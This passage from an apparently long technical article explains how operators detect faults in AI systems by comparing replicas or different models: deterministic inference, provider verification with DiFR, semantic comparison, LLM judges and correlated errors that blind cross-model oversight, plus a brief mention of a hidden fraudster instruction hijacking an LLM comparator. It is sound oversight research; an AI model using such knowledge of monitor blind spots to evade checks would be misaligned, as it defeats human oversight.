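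An earlier method, LayerCast, reduces such differences by computing with more digits. It got the share below 1 percent in every test, but not always to zero. Cooper and colleagues showed that making the rounding errors ten times smaller makes changed tokens about ten times rarer, but no level of precision eliminates them.

Their own method, ReproFuse, fixes the order of addition in the model's linear layers, which do most of its computation. It avoids the GPU's special matrix circuits, because Nvidia does not document exactly how they round and because the circuits differ between generations. It also turns off automatic tuning, in which software times several versions of a routine on the local chip and keeps the fastest. When the researchers ran the same tuning search on all three GPUs, the search produced the same settings for only three of nine calculations.

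ReproFuse's linear layers gave identical bits on all three GPUs in every case the researchers tried. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, the answer texts also matched. In the twelfth, one of 381,426 tokens differed, but the final answer was the same. Cooper and colleagues traced the difference to the H100's attention code, which ReproFuse does not control.

ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, but that does not make it as fast as ordinary serving, which can use the special matrix circuits. The GPUs' outputs also matched more closely in the text than in the underlying numbers. When Cooper and colleagues compared the leading token's margin on an H100 with its margin on the other GPUs, the two were exactly equal at only 9.6 percent of positions. An operator with such a mixture of GPUs could check that tokens match exactly but would need to allow for some difference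 in their probabilities.

### What an exact mismatch proves

Once healthy copies reliably give identical text, a mismatch proves that the two copies did not carry out the same computation. One may have a faulty chip, damaged weights, a different software version or an input the operator failed to match. The mismatch does not prove that either answer is wrong, since a fault may change only the wording. As with Tandem's lock-stepped pairs, it also doesn't identify the faulty copy. Whether to stop work until the operator finds that copy is a separate decision.

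Agreement between the two copies is weaker evidence than disagreement, because a small numerical error usually doesn't change which token scores highest. A damaged chip can therefore produce many matching answers before one differs.

Repeatable computation helped Google find hardware faults of this kind when it trained its first Gemini models. Google expected silent data corruption to affect training every week or two, according to *Gemini* (2023). Its engineers made the training system fully repeatable so that they could rerun suspicious computations and isolate the faulty machine.

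*Gemini 2.5* (Gemini Team, Google, 2025) describes a later training run in which the system immediately repeated any step whose measurements looked suspicious and compared checksums of the intermediate results from each chip. It repeated about 0.25 percent of all steps, and 6 percent of those repeats revealed real hardware corruption, or about one step in 6,700 overall. The engineers could identify a faulty chip within a few minutes, which had sometimes taken many hours in earlier runs.

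These figures don't give a failure rate for a server that runs a finished model. Each training step used thousands of chips, so the rate per chip was far lower than one in 6,700. But the system repeated only steps that looked suspicious, so the count leaves out any corruption that did not disturb the measurements.

Repeating work on the same circuit can miss a permanent fault, so the Cyclone changed the form of its second multiplication. Google's newer Ironwood chip instead repeats randomly chosen operations on neighboring circuits that would otherwise be idle, then compares the results (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, 2026). The check doesn't slow the chip, and it has repeatedly found defective chips that every other test had missed.

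Researchers often simulate such faults by flipping a single bit in a model, which may give an incomplete picture of how a faulty GPU affects the model's answers. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) describes simulations of faults in a GPU's individual logic gates. Some faults turned a result into zero, infinity or an invalid number, and most of those that flipped bits flipped more than one.

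Serving errors can affect many more requests. Anthropic's postmortem describes three bugs that lowered the quality of its Claude models in August and September 2025. The first sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It initially affected 0.8 percent of the model's requests, rising to 16 percent in the worst hour. About 30 percent of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

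Anthropic's tests missed the problems partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes and still scored well. Users' reports were confusing because each bug had different symptoms and many people noticed nothing wrong. An exact comparison can be more sensitive than a quality test because one unexpected token causes a mismatch, even if the final answer is good.

Whether a second copy would have exposed these bugs depends on what the two copies shared. If the software had chosen a server for each copy independently, about 27 percent of pairs (2 × 0.16 × 0.84) in the worst hour would have had exactly one copy on the wrong type of server, and many of those pairs would probably have produced different outputs. But follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as before, so two copies handled as one conversation might both have gone to the wrong type.

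The second bug was a wrong setting on Anthropic's servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips, that sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Two copies on those servers would both have had the wrong setting and, with identical sampling, would probably have made the same mistake. A copy on Nvidia GPUs would not have had the TPU setting. But Cooper and colleagues tested only Nvidia GPUs and describe exact agreement between different makers' chips as an open problem, so a comparison between TPUs and GPUs would have to allow for harmless differences.

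The third bug, which sometimes removed the most probable token, appeared only at certain batch sizes, so detecting it would have depended on how the copies were kept in step. Two servers with identical batches would probably have made the same mistake at the same time. With batch-invariant code, the copies should have agreed even at different batch sizes, so a mismatch would have pointed to the bug. In ordinary serving, where answers change with the batch size, the same mismatch would have looked like a rounding difference.

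None of these methods can expose an error that the model learned in training. Batch-invariant code made all 1,000 answers about Feynman identical, so if the model had learned the wrong birthplace, they could all have repeated it without a mismatch.

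## Choosing where to compare and what counts as a difference

An operator running two AI systems in parallel has to decide when to compare them and which differences to treat as a mismatch. Tandem's engineers had to make the same decisions. Between the 1980s and 2005, they moved the comparison from each operation inside a processor to the data that left it.

### From every operation to every output

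The comparator in a tightly lock-stepped machine such as the NonStop CLX detected errors almost at once, but it also treated harmless differences as failures. Bernick and colleagues pointed out that a minor design flaw could make a chip useless for lock-step even though it worked well alone. The manufacturer would be reluctant to change the design for such a small market.

In the Integrity S2, Tandem moved the comparison to global memory accesses and interrupts, so an error could stay in one processor's local memory until the next vote.

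The 2005 design moved the main comparison to output operations, which sent messages to other processors and data to disks and other devices. The voter ignored differences inside the microprocessors as long as they eventually tried to send the same output, and it let nothing onto the network until a majority agreed.

Comparing later causes fewer false alarms, but it gives an error more time to spread inside the replica and makes it harder for the operator to tell which step went wrong. The comparison also has to come before any irreversible action. If a company compared its bank statements with its invoices at the end of the month, it would see few harmless differences, but it would discover a wrong payment only after the money was gone.

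### Comparing an agent's payments before they leave

For the invoice agent, the natural point to compare the replicas is just before a payment. The agent should have no direct access to the bank. Instead, it produces a record of the proposed payment, with the invoice number, the payee's account number, the amount and the decision to pay or hold. Separate software keeps this record until the second replica has produced its own, and sends the money only if the two match. The replicas may word their reasoning differently or check the supplier's details in a different order without causing a mismatch.

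The record must not change after the comparison. HP's operating system prevented programs from modifying data during output. Similarly, the payment software should send the exact record that the comparator checked. If it asked the agent to write out the payment again, the second version could contain a new error.

Other actions, such as emailing a supplier or changing its stored bank details, need the same treatment. If one replica saves a wrong account number in the supplier's file, both replicas may use it the next day and agree on a wrong payment. Lookups can usually go ahead without a comparison, unless the query itself would send confidential data outside the company.

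Comparing the whole record also catches errors that comparing only the decisions would miss, because two models that both wrongly decide to pay an invoice may still differ on the amount or the account.

### Five levels of comparison

The operator can compare replicas at five levels, listed here roughly from the strictest to the loosest.

| Level | What must match | What it misses | What causes false alarms |
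|---|---|---|---|
| Identical numbers | Every bit of the computed probabilities or intermediate results | Faults and learned errors that both copies share | Any difference in rounding |
| Identical tokens | Every token of the text | Shared errors, and faults too small to change a token | Near ties between two tokens |
| Similar token probabilities | The probabilities, within a set tolerance | Faults smaller than the tolerance, and rare ones that disappear in an average | Different chips, serving software or prompt templates |
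| Same meaning | What the two answers assert | Shared errors, and small differences that the comparator overlooks, such as one digit | Several correct answers, or answers with different amounts of detail |
| Same action | The fields of the proposed action | Shared errors, and faults that have not yet changed an action | Two acceptable actions, or one value in two formats |

The first two levels suit copies of one model, and they work well only if the operator has made the copies' arithmetic repeatable. The last two also work with different models. Operators can use token probabilities to test whether a provider ran the right model, or to see whether a different model assigns an answer a low probability.

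A company can compare outputs at several levels at once. If it compares only payments, it won't notice a damaged chip until the damage changes a payment. It could therefore compare the action taken on every invoice and the tokens generated for a small sample of invoices.

Even comparing at the action level needs a careful rule. "1,200.00" and "1200" are the same amount, and "Acme Ltd" and "ACME Limited" may be the same supplier. Software can convert amounts to one format and compare account numbers instead of names.

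### DiFR: checking a provider despite numerical noise

A company that rents computing may want to know whether the provider runs the promised model, even though harmless rounding makes exact agreement unlikely. Karvonen and colleagues developed DiFR, short for "divergence from reference", for this purpose. Its main version, Token-DiFR, works as follows:

1. The provider generates an answer with an agreed random seed.
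2. The company feeds the prompt and the finished answer into its own trusted copy of the model. A single pass gives the score of every candidate token at every position. This is faster than generating the answer again, and one changed token doesn't make the rest diverge, because the trusted copy always continues from the provider's text.
3. The company uses the seed to recreate the random numbers that the provider should have added to the scores. The token with the highest total is the one the trusted copy would have picked.
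4. At each position, the company subtracts the total of the provider's token from the total of its own pick. The gap is zero if the tokens are the same.
5. The company caps very large gaps, averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with those from known healthy runs.

At temperature T, a token with score ℓ and random number g has a total of ℓ + T × g. Suppose the trusted copy's pick has a total of 8.31. If the provider's token has a total of 8.30, rounding could easily explain the gap of 0.01. If it has a total of 5.00, the gap is 3.31, which is much harder to explain by rounding.

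The researchers tested three models with 8 billion to 30 billion weights. With the correct settings, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. They measured detection by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen faulty batch of tokens scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation.

On the largest model, DiFR detected weights stored in 4 bits instead of 16, a common way to save memory, with an AUC above 0.999 from 300 tokens. Storing the results from earlier tokens in 8 bits was a subtler change, and took up to 10,000 tokens to detect reliably at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Even with 10,000 tokens, DiFR missed an increase in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, because the healthy runs came from several hardware setups and varied too much. When the provider and the company used the same hardware and software, a few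 thousand tokens were enough.

Averaging can also hide rare faults. The researchers simulated a bug that, for one token in 100, picked at random between the two leading candidates. The average gap didn't reveal the bug on the largest model. When they counted only the most extreme gaps, 10,000 tokens were enough to detect it perfectly.

In November 2025 they also checked five public providers of Llama 3.1 8B, using about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's output was close to the reference, and Silicon Flow's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. But Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older prompt template, which probably explained much of their difference, so a high divergence score did not prove that the model was worse.

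DiFR requires the model's weights, so customers can't use it on a closed model. It is also much better at finding a lasting fault in a provider's setup than at finding a single corrupted answer. In healthy runs of one model with 8 billion weights, about one token in 100,000 had a gap above 4.28. If the company's agent writes 2,000 tokens for each of its 10,000 daily invoices, flagging every such gap would produce about 200 false alarms a day.

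A second version, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed copies of the model's activations and can detect 4-bit weights from two tokens. The provider has to send these copies with the text. A match shows that the right model processed the text, but not that the model generated it.

### Comparing what answers mean

DiFR can't compare the answers of two different models. The models may word the same answer differently, so the operator needs a way to compare meaning.

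An influential early method looked for disagreement within one model. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) sampled ten answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning. Two answers belonged together if another language model judged that each implied the other. For a question about France's capital, "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" would form one group.

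Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread over these groups, and a high value suggests that the model is guessing. In its simplest form, it equals −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of answers in each group. If all ten answers mean the same thing, it is 0. If seven mean one thing and three another, it is about 0.61, and if all ten differ, it is about 2.3.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUC of 0.790. An ordinary entropy measure, which counted different wordings as different answers, reached 0.691.

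The method's mistakes show how hard it is to define "the same meaning". A model was asked when a British satellite broadcaster had launched its digital service, and it sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these answers in different groups and raised a false alarm. But a tiny difference can also be important. When a model was asked which protein a cancer drug targets, it sometimes gave the correct variant, G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D.

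Semantic entropy also misses errors that a model repeats every time. Two studies from 2026 therefore added other models.

*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) used five models from different developers, each with 7 to 9 billion weights. It measured how similar their answers were in meaning, with 1 meaning identical. For example, one model's answers might have an average similarity of 0.95 to each other but only 0.40 to the other models' answers. Its inconsistency with itself is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, so it appears confident. Its disagreement with the others is 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55, a sign that the confidence may be misplaced. The total score is the sum, 0.60.

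To keep the comparison fair, the researchers took either ten answers from one model or two from each of the five. The total score had a higher average AUC than self-inconsistency on every task, with the largest gain, 0.15, on questions that require several facts. Among the 5 percent of answers on which a model was most consistent, other models disagreed significantly more with the wrong answers than with the right ones. With larger commercial models on a set of factual questions, the AUC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it rose only from 0.53 to 0.58, which is not much better than guessing.

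Disagreement between models was most reliable as a sign of error on tasks where the models usually agreed when they were right. It worked poorly for summaries, because a text has many good summaries and models that are working correctly produce different ones. Payments are therefore better to compare than the agents' written explanations, since an invoice normally has one correct account and one correct amount. Comparing the explanations would probably cause many more false alarms.

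Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested a cheaper method in which the second model writes nothing. It processes the first model's answer once, and software records the probability it gives to each token. The score is one divided by the typical (geometric mean) probability. If the second model gives every token a probability of one half, the score is 2, and if it gives every token 1 percent, the score is 100. In one example, a model answered that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and the second model gave "1942" a low probability. (The correct year is 1941.)

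On multiple-choice exam questions, this score had an average AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. But comparing actual answers often worked better. In pairs where the second model was clearly more accurate, the researchers also had it write its own answer and checked whether the two answers matched. On school mathematics problems, this check had an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.62 for the score. On the exam questions, both had AUCs of about 0.75.

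The low-compute score can also penalize a correct answer for unusual wording, and it fails when both models lack the same knowledge. For one pair of almost equally accurate models, its AUC was 0.42, worse than guessing. The experiments used small models, so the exact figures may not apply to today's best models. The operator has to measure separately how often different models share errors.

### Why most alarms can be false

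A comparator that looks accurate can produce mostly false alarms when faults are rare. Suppose a fault spoils 1 request in 10,000, and the comparator detects 99 percent of the spoiled requests but raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the healthy ones. In a million requests, 100 are spoiled, and the comparator detects 99 of them. The other 999,900 are healthy and cause 9,999 false alarms. Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, or about 1 in 100.

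If p is the share of faulty requests, d the share of faults detected and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f). To make half the alarms real in this example, the operator would have to reduce the false-alarm rate from 1 percent to about 0.01 percent. Most alarms can be false even when the AUC is high, because AUC doesn't depend on how common faults are.

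The same false-alarm rate is much less of a problem when errors are common. The invoice model makes 200 wrong decisions a day. If a comparison with a different model detects half of them and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the 9,800 correct decisions, it produces 100 real alarms and 98 false ones. A loose comparison can therefore help find wrong answers even if it is almost useless for finding a rare hardware fault.

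The operator can still learn from unreliable alarms by counting them for each server. Suppose 20 servers each process 500 invoices and normally raise about five false alarms a day. If one server suddenly raises 25, it probably has a fault, even if nobody can tell which of its alarms are real. The right response to an alarm depends on how much harm a delay or a mistake would cause.

### When the comparator is itself a language model

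Tandem's voters only had to compare bits. Bernick and colleagues expected the unit containing the 2005 voter to fail far less often than a processor. A comparator that judges meaning, however, is often a language model, which may make mistakes as often as the models it checks.

The reason to use one is that simple rules can be too strict. In an example from *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025), a measure based on shared words gives "Poland" no credit when the reference answer is "The early Polish state", although both answers are acceptable.

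Tests of such judges show sizable error rates. In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), models scored sets of five answers by how well their meanings agreed. Their scores matched those of human experts exactly 66 percent of the time and were within one point 91 percent of the time. The judge in *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared answers to legal questions with official ones. It agreed with people in 88.3 percent of cases, but it rejected 15 percent of the answers that people considered correct, a rate that would produce 1,500 false alarms per 10,000 correct answers.

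Other judges are too lenient. For the three best judges in *SLMJury* (2026), 60 to 65 percent of errors came from accepting a wrong answer. *RUMBA* (2026) found that one judge was too strict, while another was too permissive and often misjudged whether two answers meant the same thing. An operator should therefore measure both kinds of error on examples with known answers before relying on a judge.

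Adding judges may help less than expected, because they can make the same errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models judged 92 cases that another judge had got wrong. They repeated its wrong verdict 55.8 percent of the time, about twice the 27.5 percent expected if their errors had been independent.

An unreliable comparator can cancel the benefit of redundancy. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studied three models that extracted official hazard codes from web pages about chemicals, with a vote on each code. If the voter fails with probability v and at least two models fail with probability m, the system fails with probability v + (1 − v) × m. Extra models can reduce m, but the failure rate cannot fall below v.

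With a perfect voter, the researchers estimated that the system would fail on 3.5 to 6.1 percent of requests. The middle of the three models failed on 8.2 to 12.6 percent when used alone. If the voter failed 5 percent of the time, the system would fail on 8.3 to 10.8 percent and lose most of its advantage over that model. The best model alone failed on at most 3.6 percent, so even a perfect voter did not clearly improve on it. The 5 percent was an assumption, and the test covered only nine substances, but the researchers' formula applies to any voter.

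Judges are more reliable when the question has a definite answer. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), two language models labeled the behavior of agents whose tools had failed. They agreed at 0.58, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. When they only had to check the agents' answers against known correct ones, agreement rose to 0.91.

For payments, ordinary code can compare the account number, the amount and the decision. The company needs a language model only to compare text without a fixed form, such as the reason for holding an invoice. Code is also harder to manipulate. If a replica copies a fraudster's hidden instruction into its explanation, a language model that compares explanations will process the instruction too and may follow it, while code that checks whether two account numbers are equal will not.

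## Measuring how often different models are wrong together

The value of a second model depends on how often it makes the same wrong decision as the first. Software engineers faced the same problem in the 1980s, when some tried to catch software errors by comparing the outputs of redundant programs, as Tandem's voters did with processors.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Three copies of one program all contain the same bugs, as Tandem found with the Unix kernel on the Integrity S2. In N-version programming, separate teams write their own programs to one specification, and the system votes on the outputs. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, conjectured that teams working separately would rarely make errors that coincide. The method was expensive because each extra version cost about as much as the first. People are trying it again now that AI has made code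 cheap to write, according to *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on the blog Shape of Code.

*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* describes the best-known test of the idea, which Knight and Leveson published in 1986. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a missile-launch decision, all from the same requirements. The versions averaged 554 lines. Each had to handle 200 test inputs correctly before the researchers ran it on a million more, chosen to resemble real use.

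Six of the 27 versions never failed, and the average version failed on 7 inputs in 10,000. If the failures had been independent, the chance of two versions failing on the same input would have been the product of their failure rates. The versions failed together more often than that, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 percent confidence level.

Groups of three versions failed on about 40 inputs per million on average, compared with about 700 for a single version, so redundancy removed most of the failures. But if the versions had failed independently, the groups would have failed on only about 1.5 inputs per million (3 × 0.0007², roughly the chance that at least two of three versions fail).

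Avizienis and three of his former students objected that the student programmers had worked casually and tested too little, and that a six-page specification left little room for different designs. In a later experiment at UCLA, programmers removed 82 faults from six versions before acceptance, and only one pair was identical.

Knight and Leveson replied that a voter compares outputs, so what matters is whether versions fail on the same input. Many of the coincident failures in their own experiment came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the program. They found no evidence that the UCLA group had tested independence. A NASA study had tested independence on 20 versions, developed by a method close to UCLA's, and had also rejected it. John Kelly, one of the critics, took part in that study.

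Separating the programmers had not prevented correlated failures either. Some worked 3,000 miles apart and had never met, yet every correlated failure involved versions from both universities. One participant with more than ten years of professional experience wrote a program whose failures coincided with those of a program by a student with none.

The experiment shows that independence can fail, but an operator can't use it to estimate how much dependence to expect elsewhere. The program was small, the programmers were students, and the researchers limited their conclusion to the one application they studied.

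### Why separate work fails together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already offered an explanation: some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Let θ(x) be the share of all possible programmers whose programs would fail on input x. The average of θ over all inputs, written E[θ], is the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a random input. Two programs chosen separately both fail on input x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives:

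P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The first term is the result if failures were independent. The second is the variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. This variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in practice separately written versions should fail together more often than independence would imply.

The same arithmetic applies to the company whose models each make 200 wrong decisions on 10,000 invoices a day. Suppose 400 of the invoices are hard, and each model has a 40 percent chance of getting a hard one wrong. Each model then makes 160 errors on the hard invoices and 40 on the 9,600 easy ones, a rate of 1 in 240 for the easy invoices. Two such models are both wrong on about 64 invoices a day (400 × 0.4², plus a fraction of one from the easy invoices), compared with 4 if every invoice were equally hard.

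Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to teams that have to use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. An input that is hard with one method may be easy with another. If θA and θB are an input's difficulties under the two methods, the chance of a joint failure is E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB). The covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. Littlewood points out in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* that deliberately different designs could therefore, in theory, fail together less often than independent ones.

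Suppose one invoice model struggles with 400 handwritten invoices and the other with 400 different invoices in foreign currencies. Each still makes 200 errors a day, but they would both be wrong on only one or two invoices. Two methods with such different weaknesses are hard to find. *Modelling software design diversity*, a 2001 review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, found clear evidence that diversity gives some gain in reliability but no agreement on how much. They concluded that engineers have to assess the dependence between the actual versions.

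### What a second model would miss

The operator can summarize that dependence between two models with the error correlation, ρ. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the two models are wrong on exactly the same cases. To calculate it, take the share of cases on which both are wrong, subtract the share that independence predicts, and divide by the standard deviations of the two models' errors. For a model with error rate p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Rearranging gives the chance that both are wrong:

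P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula for false agreement between two models that judge whether claims are true. The formula also fits the choice between paying and holding an invoice, where two models that are both wrong always agree.

If each model has an error rate of 2 percent and ρ is 0.3, the probability that both are wrong on the same invoice is 0.0004 + 0.3 × 0.0196 = 0.00628, or about 63 invoices a day. The next table shows how this result changes with ρ.

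| Error correlation ρ | Both wrong, no alarm | First model's errors exposed | Disagreements to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 98% | 392 |
| 0.1 | 24 | 88% | 353 |
| 0.3 | 63 | 69% | 274 |
| 0.6 | 122 | 39% | 157 |

The third column is detection coverage. As ρ rises, the comparison exposes fewer errors and reviewers have less to do. An operator could easily mistake a drop in disagreements for an improvement in the models.

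Two models can't both be wrong more often than the more accurate one is wrong. In an example from Gorbett and colleagues, models with error rates of 10 and 5 percent are both wrong on 0.5 percent of cases if their errors are independent, but on 5 percent if the weaker model is wrong every time the better one is. Each model's accuracy is the same in both situations.

When errors are rare, nearly all joint errors come from correlation. In the invoice example, the second term of the formula accounts for 59 of the 63 joint errors. At an error rate of 20 percent and the same ρ, the two terms would be 4 and 4.8 percent, so the models' accuracy would matter about as much as their correlation.

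### How closely models' errors coincide

Accurate models agree mostly because they are both right, so their overall agreement is a poor measure of how often they are wrong together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* therefore measured how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong, using multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On Helm, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the average was 60 percent, compared with 33 percent if models picked randomly among the wrong answers. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the average was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random picks.

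A positive ρ means that the models tend to fail on the same cases, and the leaderboard figure shows how often they then give the same wrong answer. An operator who compares more than a yes-or-no decision needs both. If the two invoice models were both wrong on 63 payment records a day, and gave the same wrong record in 60 percent of those cases, about 38 errors would pass without an alarm and the other 25 would cause a mismatch.

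A few pairs of models on the leaderboards made almost identical errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the Helm questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no published connection between them. An operator who chose that pair because the developers were different would have detected almost none of the errors on those questions by comparing the models' answers.

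More accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, which studied 130 models using a similarity measure that subtracts the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group that came from other developers. Question difficulty did not explain the trend, because similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions.

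Both studies used multiple-choice questions and models that are now old, so their exact figures may not hold for current models. The trend is still a reason to repeat the measurement after every upgrade, because a new model may make fewer errors than the old one but share more of them with its partner.

Shared errors also distort one model's judgment of another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from other models without a list of correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct, and 67 percent of a large Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent.

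#### Choosing models from different developers

An obvious remedy is to pair models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 models from five families, ranging from 1.7 billion to 405 billion weights. The models judged claims from five datasets, and the researchers counted a false agreement when both models in a pair accepted a false claim. Most verdicts came from probes, simple classifiers trained to recognize true claims from a model's internal activations.

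With one kind of probe, the average ρ fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, but false agreement fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent of false claims. With another kind, ρ fell from 0.42 to 0.35, and false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. This was partly because two families each contained a single, less accurate model, which appeared only in cross-family pairs. Without these families, false agreement for the second kind of probe was 8.4 percent both within and across families. False agreement varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5 to 29 percent.

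Accuracy made a larger difference. The researchers compared the probes with the models' own yes-or-no outputs, adjusted to accept the same number of claims. Two outputs both accepted 13.3 percent of false claims, while two probes both accepted 9.1 percent. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as the outputs', so the improvement came from making fewer errors. Even with probes, disagreement exposed only about 40 percent of the more accurate probe's errors.

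These results probably understate how much a more diverse pair could help the invoice company. The probes were wrong in about a fifth of cases, and at that rate much of the overlap would occur even if the errors were independent. At an error rate of 2 percent, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 would reduce joint errors from about 75 a day to 55. But nobody has shown that a change of family reduces ρ by that much when errors are so rare.

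Whether two models come from different developers is also a weak guide to ρ. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The average error correlation was about 0.44 for model pairs from the same family and 0.39 for pairs from different families. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different families, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60.

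Kohli converted the correlations into "effective votes", the number of independent models that would carry as much information as the group. For k models with an average correlation of ρ, this number is k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ). Nine models with an average correlation of 0.391 provide 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, effective votes. Adding more models at that correlation could never raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

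Complete agreement was therefore weaker evidence than it seemed. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them (9.1 percent). Kohli would have expected about 0.02 percent if the errors had been independent. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

Many of these items were ambiguous, and the answer counted as correct was the one most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable answers that the majority did not pick. But on a separate test with definite correct answers, the nine models were still worth only about two votes.

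### Why pairs say little about larger pools

With three or more models, the operator also needs the all-wrong rate, β, the share of cases that every model gets wrong. A system that selects one of the models' answers, by voting or any other method, can't be right more often than 1 − β. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, shows that the operator can't calculate β from correlations between pairs of models, however accurately the operator measures them.

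Suppose, as before, that a company has 400 hard invoices and each model has a 40 percent chance of getting each one wrong. At a second company, 62 invoices are perfect forgeries that fool every model, and each model makes another 138 errors at random. Every model again makes 200 errors a day, and any two are again both wrong on about 64 invoices. The two companies would measure almost the same error rates and the same ρ, about 0.31, but adding models would help only the first.

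| Models in the pool | All wrong, 400 hard invoices | All wrong, 62 perfect forgeries |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 64 |
| 3 | 26 | 62 |
| 10 | Fewer than 1 | 62 |

Real pools seem to contain some cases of the second kind. Chen gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All the models failed on the same 17 problems, so β was 5.2 percent. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted about 2.1 percent. When Chen drew smaller pools at random, the prediction was accurate for pools of two and became less accurate as the pools grew.

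The format of the task also mattered. On each of 130 multiple-choice, graduate-level science questions, at least one of the 52 tested models chose the right answer. Chen then removed the answer options from questions in the same set and had a panel of five language models grade the free-text answers. Every model failed on the same 10 of 79 questions, or 12.7 percent. In a large pool, some model will usually pick the right option by luck, which lowers β but doesn't help anyone who can't tell which model was lucky.

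Choosing between "pay" and "hold" is like answering a multiple-choice question, while reading an account number from a scanned invoice is like answering the free-text version. The company should therefore measure β separately for each task, because a low β for the payment decisions may not apply to the account numbers.

### When different models do help

A second model is still useful. At a ρ of 0.3, it would expose 137 of the first model's 200 errors a day. There is also direct evidence that a diverse pool of models can beat a pool of similar ones when its members are about equally good.

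Chen compared answers from several models with repeated answers from the single best model. The mixed group came from six models with accuracies between 74 and 86.5 percent. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.80 for the best model's repeated answers. With three answers from each, the mixed group was more accurate by 2.7 percentage points on average. Chen repeated the test with 60 different divisions of the data, and the mixed group was more accurate every time, by 1 to 5 points.

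On the mathematics problems, where the different models' errors were more correlated (0.59), the advantage fell to 2 points and was no longer statistically significant. Chen regards the benefit as supported in only one setting. The advantage also disappeared when the models were of unequal quality. Across all 455 possible groups of three from a pool of 15 models, a simple vote was on average less accurate than the group's best member, by 2 points on easier questions and 10 points on harder ones.

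Those comparisons concern which answer to accept. An operator who only wants an alarm can better tolerate a weaker second model, because its wrong answers trigger reviews instead of outvoting right ones, though there will be more reviews. Suppose the company replaces its second model with one whose errors are half as correlated with the first model's (a ρ of 0.15) but three times as common (6 percent). Both models would be wrong on about 62 invoices a day, almost the same as before, while disagreements would rise from 274 to 676.

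### Measuring shared errors on one's own task

A company can't use published averages to choose a pair of models, because pairs differ so much. It has to run the candidate models on a random sample of its own invoices, find out the correct decision for each invoice, and count how many each pair gets wrong together. The people who label the sample should not see the models' answers, which might influence them.

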